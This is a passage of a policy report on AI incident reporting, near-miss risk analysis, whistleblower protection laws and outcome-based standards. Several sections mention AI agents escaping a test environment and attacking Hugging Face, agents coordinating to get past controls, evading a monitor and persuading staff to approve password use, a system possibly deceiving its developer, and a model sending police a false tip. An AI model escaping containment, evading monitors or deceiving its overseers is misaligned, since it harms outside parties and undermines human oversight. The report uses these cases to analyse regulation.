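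The prospect of lawsuits and fines can discourage a company from reporting an incident. Suppose that these would cost the company L once the authorities knew about the incident, that the penalty for hiding it is P, and that the authorities have a chance q of finding out anyway. Reporting costs L, while hiding costs q(L + P) on average, so hiding is cheaper whenever q is less than L/(L + P). If L is $20 million and P is $1 million, the company saves money on average by hiding the incident unless the chance of discovery is above about 95 percent.

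Real companies also care about their reputation, and many of their employees would refuse to hide a serious incident. Even so, a penalty as low as SB 53's adds little pressure to report. Legislators could raise the penalty or create a safe harbor, which protects companies that report promptly from some legal consequences. If a safe harbor halved a reporting company's costs to $10 million, hiding the incident would save money on average only if the chance of discovery was below about 48 percent.

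Under the EU's Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this does not protect the company from a fine. LawAI suggests that the AI Office could treat providers who report all their incidents as acting in good faith. GovAI wants authorities to test safe harbors in pilot programs. The White House task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a page on a software vendor's site. CNA's account of the task force's November 12 meeting mentions legal protection only for operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, so it is uncertain how far the plan for developers has progressed.

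A safe harbor that protects companies that report incidents only from regulators' fines leaves injured people free to sue, but protection from all liability would make victims bear their own losses. Full protection could also reward recklessness if it let a company take any risk and escape the consequences by reporting promptly. A narrower version would protect only companies that had kept adequate safeguards and preserved the evidence.

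### Reporting beyond frontier models

Matias and Zhang think that laws like New York's cover too few incidents. Developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026. Half of the agents that people downloaded could operate in unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Muse, a system for agents that Meta released in September, soon had more than four million users. Most incidents with such agents would fall outside a reporting duty that applies only to developers of the largest models and only to the most serious harm.

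Matias and Zhang would judge risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can operate. On this view, a small model that can move money in a hospital's accounts would count as riskier than a larger one that only writes poems. They also want common standards for reporting and analyzing incidents, because otherwise companies will describe similar failures differently and nobody will be able to compare them.

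Matias and Zhang's proposal makes over-reporting more likely, since millions of people and businesses could file reports. They want New York to build infrastructure that makes reporting easy and to set strong standards for disclosing conflicts of interest. A small clinic can hardly match OpenAI's legal department, but it could fill in a one-page form. The state could then ask for a full investigation only when several forms pointed to the same fault.

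### Reporting when the design changes

The trigger is again the least durable part of the state laws. If the small efficient lab's model escaped from a test and attacked another company, California would encourage a report but could not require one, however dangerous the event. Moran's bill would handle this case better because Commerce could designate the model based on its capabilities. But officials would have to know the lab existed and have some evidence of what its model could do, probably before the first incident.

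Reporting an incident requires little knowledge of how a system works. People can recognize a break-in, a false police tip or an unauthorized payment whether a language model or some other design was responsible. Where the legal definitions mention "model weights", legislators could instead refer to the files or parts needed to run the system. Mandatory reporting also suits systems that learn continually, since an incident can start the reporting deadline without a new version or release.

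Evidence would be harder to collect. The copy of the continual learner that caused an incident may have changed by the time an investigator examines it, so its developer would need to save frequent copies of its state. NIST's practices include keeping records of an agent's reasoning, but the unreadable system would not provide such records. Investigators could still reconstruct its actions from logs on the computers it reached. They would find it difficult, however, to show that it had deceived its developer rather than made a mistake, and California's definition may require deception.

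Most reporting laws would not work for the local system, because its developer might never learn what a copy had done, and the reporting deadline would then never start. Victims and distributors could file reports to describe the damage and warn others, but the authority might have no one it could order to fix the fault.

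## What other industries have learned from near misses

Neither California nor the EU requires AI developers to report near misses, but some other industries have collected such reports for decades. Nuclear and airline disasters are too rare for people to learn enough from them alone, and most happen only when several things fail at once. For example, a nuclear plant might lose power from the grid, its emergency generators might fail to start, and its staff might not restore power in time. Losing grid power is much more common than all three failures together, and each time it happens, investigators can ask how close the plant came to an accident.

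### How nuclear regulators score a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has analyzed near misses since 1979 through its Accident Sequence Precursor Program. A precursor is an event that could form part of a chain leading to reactor core damage. In 1978, an expert committee recommended analyzing such events, and the program began shortly after part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in March 1979.

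The analysts work mainly from reports that plants must file by law. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a national laboratory first screens out about 85 percent of them. An analyst reviews the rest and, where a simple calculation isn't enough, adjusts a computer model of that plant to match the event. The model contains the sequences of failures that could damage the core, with the probability of each failure. The analyst marks the equipment that broke as failed, keeps the usual failure probabilities for the rest, and allows for repairs the staff might have made.

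If an event disrupted the plant, such as a loss of outside power, the analyst estimates the probability that core damage would have followed. If a safety device was out of order but was not needed during that time, the analyst estimates how much the fault added to the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor if the estimate is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

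The method can also reveal faults that overlapped without anyone noticing. In one of the NRC's illustrations, an emergency generator fails its monthly test, and engineers find that it could not have worked at any time since the previous test. The other generator was out of service for five days of maintenance during that month, so the plant had no working emergency generator for those five days.

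Adding up the results gives an estimate of risk. If event *i* had a probability pᵢ of ending in an accident, the expected number of accidents from *n* such events is p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019) divides each year's total by the years of reactor operation to get an average per plant. The total can rise or fall while the number of accidents stays at zero.

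For the first study, analysts examined about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors. Sattison (2004) recounts in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* that they estimated 2.3 × 10⁻³ cases of severe core damage per reactor-year, or about one every 435 reactor-years. The estimate for 1980 and 1981 was 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, or about one every 6,250. Sattison attributes the improvement partly to more reliable systems and added protection. But he warns against reading an overall trend into the program's reports, because the analysts kept changing their models and selection criteria.

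A few events account for much of the estimated risk, which a simple count of reports would not show. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking coolant had corroded a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The plant's emergency cooling system also had weaknesses that might have made a leak harder to control. Nobody was hurt, but the NRC put the probability of core damage at about six in 1,000. That precursor made up about 24 percent of the total risk from the 292 precursors between 1999 and 2018. Two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 carried about 65 percent of that decade's total, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025).

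Some faults also stayed hidden for years. Of the 90 precursors from 2009 to 2018 that involved faulty equipment or similar conditions, 23 had existed for at least a decade, and nine of those had been there since the plant was built.

The NRC can rely on the reports because it stations inspectors at every plant and can impose severe penalties. Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute". Even so, one of the ten precursors identified in 2024 came from an inspection finding, and the plant had filed no report on it. Regulators have no comparable inspectors inside AI laboratories.

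### A worked example

The following example and its numbers are invented. A company runs AI agents in an isolated environment. If an agent gets out, a monitor should stop it, and if the monitor misses it, an employee still has to approve the use of any password. Tests suggest that the monitor misses 10 percent of escaped agents and that the employee wrongly approves 5 percent of requests. An agent gets out about one week in ten.

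The company has no accidents in its first year, but it files six reports.

| Event | Number | Chance of an accident each time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent gets out while the monitor is working | 4 | 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 | 0.02 |
| An agent gets out while the monitor is switched off | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The monitor fails for a week, but no agent gets out | 1 | 0.10 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.0045 | 0.0045 |
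| **Sum** | **6** | | **0.0745** |

The last calculation includes only the risk that the broken monitor added, since a working monitor would have missed some agents anyway. The company should expect about 0.07 accidents a year, or one every 13 years. By the rule of three, a year without accidents could rule out only a rate above three a year. The company can also use the sum to decide where to start. One event accounts for two-thirds of the risk, and a rule against running agents without the monitor would prevent it.

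### Pilots who report their own mistakes

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood what an air traffic controller had cleared them to do. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

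The Federal Aviation Administration started a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which cannot punish them, has collected the reports since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use it. NASA's staff return the part of the form that identifies the sender, stamped with the date as proof of filing, and remove identifying details from the rest. They add many of the reports to a public database and send alerts about urgent hazards to people who can correct them.

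The protection from punishment is limited. FAA rules bar the agency from using a report as evidence against the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the person sent NASA a report within ten days, and the person had no other violation on record in the previous five years. This protection is narrower than the broadest safe harbors proposed for AI companies, and victims can still sue.

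The system receives roughly 100,000 reports in a typical recent year. NASA warns that report counts cannot show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary. At most, they give a minimum for how often the problem occurs.

It is also hard to say how many lives the system has saved. Fatal airline accidents have become much rarer since 1976, but in the same decades airlines adopted terrain warnings, collision-avoidance equipment, better crew training and more reliable engines. There was no similar country without a reporting system to compare against. It is fair to credit the system with bringing hazards such as confusing charts and procedures to the attention of people who could fix them, but not with a particular share of the fall in deaths.

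### Crashes of automated vehicles

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required reports on automated vehicles since June 2021. Its Standing General Order covers systems that do all the driving under some conditions and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. A company must report certain crashes if the system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies originally had one day to report a serious crash after learning of it, and a 2025 amendment extended this to five days.

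The order applies regardless of the technology used to drive the car. Waymo's robotaxis combine cameras with radar and laser sensors, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras, but the duty to report depends on what the system does and whether it crashed. NHTSA used its existing powers to investigate vehicle defects, so it did not need a new law on AI. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that existing authorities could often deal with problems found through AI incident reports in the same way.

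The order has helped NHTSA find patterns. In October 2024, it opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million Teslas after it found four reports of crashes that happened while the company's Full Self-Driving software was in use and visibility was poor, such as in fog or sun glare. One of those crashes killed a pedestrian. A police department that handled only one of the crashes might have seen it as an ordinary collision.

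The data are much less useful for comparing companies. The first release, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems over about ten months, and Tesla accounted for 273 of them. NHTSA cautioned that it did not know how many miles each company's cars had driven with the systems on. Teslas can send crash data to the company automatically, whereas some other makers might learn of a crash only from a customer's complaint. A company whose cars detect more crashes will therefore tend to look more dangerous.

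Even Tesla misses many crashes. In April 2024, NHTSA reported that the company mostly received data only from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and that airbags deploy in only about 18 percent of crashes reported to police. In 2025, the agency began examining why Tesla had filed some reports months late. Mileage figures like California's would help, but crash rates would still be wrong if companies detected different shares of their crashes.

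A reporting company may also leave out the most important fact. On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise reported the collision to NHTSA the next day but left out the dragging, although some of its employees already knew about it from video.

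California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on October 24, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise then recalled the software in 950 vehicles. In 2024, it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and, in a separate criminal case, admitted filing a false report. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

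The omission mattered for safety as well as honesty. The first collision was largely the fault of a human driver and revealed little about Cruise's system, but the dragging showed that the car could misidentify where it had hit someone and then carry out a maneuver that made the injuries worse. The same defect could have injured people in other cities where Cruise operated.

### Do small accidents predict large ones?

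In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, estimated that for every accident causing a major injury, there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Safety managers often drew this as a triangle. Many concluded that if a company reduced the minor accidents at the base, the major ones at the top would fall in proportion.

Critics doubt both the numbers and the conclusion. Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, reported in 2011 that Heinrich's original records were no longer available, so nobody could check how he had reached the ratio. The conclusion does not follow from the ratio anyway. Cut fingers and explosions may have different causes, so safer gloves can reduce cuts without making explosions less likely. Before an explosion killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery in March 2005, BP had relied on the refinery's good record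 on personal injuries as a sign that its chemical processes were safe too.

Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang found in 2000 that US airlines with more nonfatal incidents tended to have lower passenger death rates. One possible reason is that safer airlines report small problems more readily. If so, an official who punished an airline for filing many reports might be punishing the most careful company.

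Other evidence supports learning from small events. Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf compared near misses and accidents on British railways in 2004 and found broadly similar causes. Linda Bellamy's 2015 study of Dutch workplace accidents found that the ratio of fatal to nonfatal accidents varied a lot between hazards, but that learning from smaller accidents could help prevent larger ones involving the same hazard. Heinrich's idea is therefore defensible only in a narrow form, that a near miss is informative about a disaster if both could follow from the same failures. The NRC's method fits this version because analysts weight each event by the barriers that remained and don't assume a fixed ratio.

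### When the model of the barriers is wrong

The nuclear method works only if analysts know which barriers stand between an event and a disaster, and how those barriers fail. The NRC had a good starting point, since the first full risk study of commercial reactors was completed in 1975. Engineers can also test pumps and valves thousands of times. Unlike a valve, an AI agent might look for a way around the backup controls. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also exchanged messages, so the failure of one agent's controls could help others escape theirs. Multiplying the barriers' separate failure rates would then underestimate the risk.

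Suppose the company in the invented example replaces its agents with a new design. These agents are better at avoiding the monitor, which now misses 80 percent of them. They are also more persuasive, so the employee wrongly approves 20 percent of their requests. If the company files six reports again the next year, an analyst using the old figures will still calculate about 0.07 expected accidents. The correct figure is 0.84, or about one every 14 months.

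If each report recorded which barrier had stopped the agent, the analyst would probably notice that the monitor had missed most of the escapes, and could correct this mistake. California does not require that detail in its short incident reports. The continual learner would make the correction harder, because its ability to get past a barrier might change again before anyone had collected enough events.

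Even detailed reports would not help much if the new design could cause harm in a way that the risk model did not include. The unreadable system might lack a barrier that analysts had counted on, such as a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning. Reports could still arrive in the usual form, and analysts could still calculate a precise number from them without accounting for the missing barrier.

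Nuclear engineers have faced a milder version of this problem. NRC (1998) noted that boiling-water reactors, one of the two main American types, had produced fewer precursors than their share of the fleet would suggest. NRC staff attributed the reactors' lower estimated risk to design features, including more systems for injecting cooling water. When staff belatedly analyzed events from 1982 and 1983, they cautioned that later changes to plants might have made some of those events much less likely or even impossible. Engineers understood all these reactors well, but the program still needed separate models. The early ones covered broad types of reactor, and by 1994 analysts were using 75 plant-specific models.

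Sattison offers regulators a way to notice when a model is out of date. If analysts observe important events that fit none of its accident sequences, he writes, the model may be inadequate. In 1990, for instance, analysts identified 28 precursors and another 53 potentially significant events that they could not practically analyze or had too little information about. An AI agency could keep a similar list and publish its length. If the list grew after developers adopted a new design, the agency would have a reason to distrust its risk estimates and ask for new tests of the barriers before the next report.

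## Protecting whistleblowers

Regulators have no inspectors inside AI laboratories, so they mostly depend on someone in the company to tell them when a developer omits something from an incident report or decides that an event does not need one. That person may lose their job, future work in a small industry and a large holding of shares.

### OpenAI's exit terms and the "right to warn"

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. He refused, putting at risk nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the terms that May. Such agreements matter because former employees can otherwise speak without fear of being fired.

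In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

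A more recent dispute shows how hard it can be to establish why an employer fired someone. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the firing and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell from these statements which account is right.

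### What a protection law must settle

Suppose an engineer warns a regulator about a model and loses her job a month later. Whether a court can help her depends on the answers to six legal questions.

- **Who has protection?** A law may cover only employees, or also contractors, former staff and job applicants.
- **Which concerns count?** Some laws require a suspected violation of law, while others also cover dangers that no law forbids. Most protect a worker who was mistaken but had good reason for the belief.
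- **Who may receive the concern?** The list may include managers, regulators, legislators or journalists.
- **What is retaliation?** An employer can fire someone, but it can also demote her, cancel her shares or enforce a secrecy agreement.
- **Who must prove the motive?** The employer usually holds the messages and personnel files that show why it acted.
- **What can the worker recover?** She may get her job back, lost pay, damages or only her legal fees.

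A whistleblower can lose an otherwise strong case by failing to meet one legal requirement. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects workers who report fraud at publicly traded companies. Richard Moberly's "Unfulfilled Expectations" (2007) found that in the law's first three years, only 3.6 percent of workers who complained won at the initial stage, and 6.5 percent of those who appealed to an administrative judge won there, though some others settled. Officials often rejected claims because the law did not cover the worker or the disclosure, so they never decided whether the employer had punished the worker for reporting.

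### Dangers that no law forbids

A law that protects only reports of illegality does little to help AI workers, because most of what they might warn about is legal. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* gives the example of an engineer who sees a model show dangerous abilities in a test before release. The danger may be serious, but the company may not have broken any law by building the model.

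According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, California's general whistleblower law covers employees who report violations of law, but not contractors or people who report a substantial and specific risk to public health and safety. New York's general law is broader on both points.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer had warned an agency in June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, that agents could escape from the company's test environment. The breach may have been illegal, but it had not happened yet, and running a poorly isolated test was not in itself a crime. Under a law that protects only reports of illegal conduct, the engineer would have needed to identify a rule the company was already breaking.

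SB 53 partly fills this gap by creating rules whose violation employees can report. If OpenAI's published safety framework had promised a particular kind of isolation and the company had not provided it, the engineer could have reported a violation of SB 53. But the framework helps employees identify violations only for dangers that the company has promised to control.

### How three laws answer the questions

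The table compares the California Legislature's *SB 53* with the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which is still a bill, and the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which now covers reports of AI Act violations.

| | California SB 53 | Federal bill | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors | Workers, contractors, former staff, applicants and others who learn of a breach through work |
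| Concerns | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | AI-related violations of federal law; failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI | Breaches of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose |
| Recipients | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, some colleagues | The company and public authorities; in some cases, the public |
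| Retaliation | Any retaliation, and any rule or contract that prevents disclosure | Dismissal, demotion, threats, blacklisting, harassment and other discrimination | Any unjustified harm to the worker because of the report |
| Proof | Worker shows that the report contributed; employer must then show that it would have acted anyway | The same | Worker shows a report and a harm; employer must then justify its action |
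| Remedy | Court orders and legal fees; damages are disputed | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs | Full compensation under national law |

### California's protections and who lost them

SB 53's rule on proof favors workers. An employee must show only that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order the developer to stop retaliating while the case continues. In deciding, the judge must consider whether refusing the order would frighten other employees. An appeal does not suspend the order.

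Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. They must update the reporting employee on the investigation every month and share reports with officers and directors every three months, but they must not show a report to any officer or director accused in it. All frontier developers must tell covered employees about their rights.

However, few people qualify for these protections. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that an earlier version of the bill covered employees and contractors of large developers. A later legislative analysis lists "Removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among the amendments. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that late concessions limited coverage to certain safety staff.

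SB 53's whistleblower protections leave out contractors. This is a serious omission because the Institute for Law & AI points out that AI companies often use contractors for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. A contractor hired to find dangerous behavior may have better evidence of it than most of the permanent staff. The protections also leave out an employee who works on something like a model's speed and happens to notice a danger. California's general whistleblower law still protects that employee for reporting a violation of SB 53, but not for reporting a danger that breaks no rule.

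The required danger is also very large, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, considers this threshold too high and says workers would have to show more than a good-faith belief. The statute requires "reasonable cause to believe", so workers do not have to prove that the catastrophe would happen. But a careful engineer might doubt that a danger would kill 51 people rather than 40, and a lawyer might then advise her to stay silent. The concerns that the OpenAI executive raised in January 2026 would probably fall outside this part of the law for the same reason.

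Lawyers disagree about what a worker who wins a case would receive. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) says employees may seek damages for any harm they suffer. Luskin says the statute does not specify damages or back pay. But it preserves remedies under other state laws, and she thinks a fired worker might have a strong claim under California's court-made rules on wrongful discharge.

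There is no official count yet of how many workers have used the law. Employee reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Attorney General's first anonymized summary for the Legislature is not due until January 1, 2027.

### The federal bill and the move to court

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would protect a worker who reasonably believes that a company has failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used the phrase "substantial and specific danger" for decades to protect government employees, and that courts have not required a catastrophe for it to apply.

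The bill would have given the engineer in the Hugging Face example a better but still uncertain claim. The bill covers a failure to respond to a danger, so the company could argue that it was still working on a response when she went to the agency. The bill would also void any contract that waives its protections or sends a dispute to private arbitration first.

A worker would start by complaining to the Department of Labor. If the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days, and the worker had not delayed it in bad faith, she could take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. Lawyers call this a "kick-out" provision, and Sarbanes-Oxley has one with the same time limit. Asterisk argues that the provision would stop an unfriendly administration from blocking a case by failing to act on it.

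The department could still defeat the purpose by rejecting the complaint before the 180 days run out. The worker could then appeal, but an appeals court would normally review the department's record rather than hold a new trial. Six months is also a long time to wait without a salary. And the bill borrows its procedures from an aviation whistleblower law that gives workers only 90 days to file a complaint, so a worker who relied on the bill's six-year limit for lawsuits might miss an earlier deadline.

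Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. It falls under the Senate's health and labor committee, which Senator Chuck Grassley does not lead, according to his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. In late September, he tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), which described the bill as still pending on November 5. A single objection blocks such a request, and KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) reports that many such requests failed in the last week before the election campaign.

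At the start of December, lawmakers were still negotiating the defense bill, and Lau and colleagues described efforts to add other technology measures to it. If the protections do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Europe's directive and the AI Office channel

The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields such as product safety and data protection. From August 2, 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of that Act. The AI Office opened an encrypted channel in November 2025 through which people can report anonymously and exchange messages with officials. For about eight months before the extension, workers could use the channel without being sure that the directive would protect them from retaliation.

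The directive's protection also depends on a breach of law, but this is less restrictive in Europe because the AI Act imposes broad duties. Companies with the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, so a worker who reports that managers ignored a serious danger may be reporting a breach. However, the Act may not apply if the company uses the model only internally.

The directive also protects a worker who goes to a journalist if the company and the authorities have failed to act in time, or if the worker has reasonable grounds to believe that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. The "right to warn" letter called for something similar, but neither SB 53 nor the federal bill covers disclosures to journalists.

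Most employees of the leading developers work in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco could send the AI Office a report, but if she were fired for it, she would probably struggle to get her job back through a European court.

### Who exposes wrongdoing, and whether money helps

In "Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who had exposed each of 216 alleged frauds that came to light at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They credited employees with 17 percent of detections, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Of the employees whose names became known, 82 percent said that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

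Financial rewards seem to have led more employees to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the federal government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Such suits are common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14 percent in industries where the rewards were not available. Healthcare also differs from other industries in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

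Later research used better comparisons. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied court rulings that made rewards under the False Claims Act more attractive in some parts of the United States. Workers there filed more lawsuits, and a larger share of the suits ended in settlements, which suggests that the money did not mainly attract baseless claims. In a laboratory experiment, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) found that rewards made participants more likely to report wrongdoing, but that the prospect of social judgment made them less willing to report when the public could not see the harm. The same prospect could discourage AI workers from warning of a danger before anyone has suffered from it.

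Rewards can still produce many useless reports. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. In the 2024 fiscal year, it received about 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people.

The federal AI bill offers no rewards, as Legal 500 points out, and a share of California's penalties would be small. At the SEC's rates, a whistleblower would receive between $100,000 and $300,000 from the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million, and even at the highest rate, a worker would have to expose seven violations that each drew the maximum penalty to make up for a loss of that size.

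Evidence from fraud cases may not apply directly to AI. Fraud is illegal and usually leaves records that an investigator can check, but a warning about a future model may depend on a technical judgment that other experts dispute. If rewards depend on penalties, a worker whose warning led the company to fix a problem before it broke the law would get nothing.

### Reports about a different kind of system

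The duty not to punish a whistleblower does not depend on how an AI system works. Courts can also keep enforcing it as systems change, because they can decide why a company fired someone without understanding the system in detail. They might still have to decide whether the worker's fear was reasonable.

SB 53's trigger is the part most likely to fail, because the law protects only workers at frontier developers. Employees of the small efficient lab would have no protection under it. The federal bill would cover them because it has no computing threshold and applies to almost any business that pays people to work. Its definition of artificial intelligence includes systems that learn from experience, whatever method they use. The definition excludes common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors, and a company might try to claim that exclusion for an assistant built into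 office software.

Whistleblowing depends on people who know what is happening and understand it. An engineer could report that the continual learner's developer had stopped checking its copies, even if no new version had been released. Staff working on the unreadable system could report skipped tests or pressure from managers, but might know no more than anyone else about whether the system was deceptive. Employees of the local system's developer could raise concerns before it published the weights. Afterward, many of the people who altered copies would be working at home, with no colleagues to notice what they were doing.

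Whistleblowing probably also becomes less reliable as teams get smaller, though this is an inference, not a research finding. Suppose each person who knows about a danger has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If *n* people know, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 99 percent with 100 people, 40 percent with ten and 14 percent with three. Real colleagues influence one another, so the true figures could be higher or lower. Anonymity is also harder in a small team, since managers can often guess which of three people wrote a report. The EU directive generally requires internal reporting channels only at organizations with at least 50 workers, so the small efficient lab, with 40, would not need one.

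The same inference applies if AI systems do more of the research. A company might then run hundreds of experiments that only a few employees follow closely, and those employees might see summaries written by the systems they were supposed to check. AI agents might report dangers themselves, but the false tip an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 suggests officials could not simply trust them. Officials would still need a person who knew the experiments well enough to say which records were missing.

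## Standards that fix the outcome and leave the method open

Safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblowers give outsiders information, but none of them sets the level of safety an AI system has to meet. An outcome-based standard would set that level and let the maker choose how to reach it, so it seems well suited to a technology whose methods may change.

### Three ways to write a rule

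Suppose a legislature wants to prevent another breach like the one at Hugging Face. It could prescribe a method, such as running test agents only on computers with no internet connection. It could require a management process, in which the developer writes a plan for containing its agents, follows it and reviews it every year. Or it could require a result, such as that no test agent reaches an outside computer, and let developers choose the precautions.

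Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management Based Regulation*, consider when to require a method, a result or a process. A prescribed method suits an industry whose firms are much alike, since one solution will work for most of them. If firms differ, it is better to require a result, as long as officials can measure it at little expense. If firms differ and officials can't measure the result, a required process may be the best option. SB 53's safety frameworks take this process-based approach, as does ISO/IEC 42001, which Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, describe as the first management-system standard for AI.

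Rules that require results are popular with governments, but *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) found that the case for them was still largely theoretical. Coglianese advises officials to look closely at how they would enforce each alternative. In practice, officials must be able to measure the result, attribute it to the company they regulate, and check it early enough to correct a failure.

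American rules on child-resistant packaging come close to meeting all three conditions. A package passes if at least 80 percent of the young children in a test group still can't open it after a demonstration, and at least 90 percent of the adults can. The maker may use any design and can run the test before selling any packages. But the adult test group originally included nobody over 45, and some older people who couldn't open packages that had passed left the caps off. Regulators changed the adult test group in 1995.

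### New Zealand's leaking homes

New Zealand replaced detailed building rules with a performance-based code in the early 1990s. The code required roofs and outside walls to keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage. Builders could use a government-approved solution or persuade the local council or a private certifier that another design would work.

Many builders adopted a style with smooth, plaster-like cladding and little or no roof overhang. Water got in around windows and joints and stayed there, because the walls often had no drained gap behind the cladding. From the late 1990s, many builders also used untreated timber frames, which rotted quickly once wet. In 2009, the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected, with a range of 22,000 to 89,000. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012) report in *Weathertight buildings* that it put the cost at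 11.3 billion New Zealand dollars. They also note that many people regard the case as a model of how not to regulate by performance.

The code required a sensible result, but an inspector looking at a finished wall couldn't tell whether it would stay dry for decades. When a wall did leak, the architect, builder, cladding maker and council could blame one another. According to Regulatory Toolkit's *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation*, councils also applied the code separately and got weak feedback about what was going wrong. Insurance and lawsuits were supposed to put a price on bad building, but they did not identify the main causes of the leaks well enough to do so.

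The freedom to choose a method contributed to the damage, but so did a rule about methods. Untreated timber spread after the government accepted it in one of its own approved solutions. *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, a thesis on New Zealand's building controls, puts much of the blame on missing institutions. It argues that the country needed bodies that could pool knowledge and decide whether to allow a novel technology when nobody could measure in advance how it would perform. An AI regulator would face that decision with every new design.

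### Volkswagen and the emissions test

American limits on car exhaust avoided New Zealand's measurement problem. Diesel cars like Volkswagen's were allowed to emit no more than 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, and a laboratory could check this precisely by running a car on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds.

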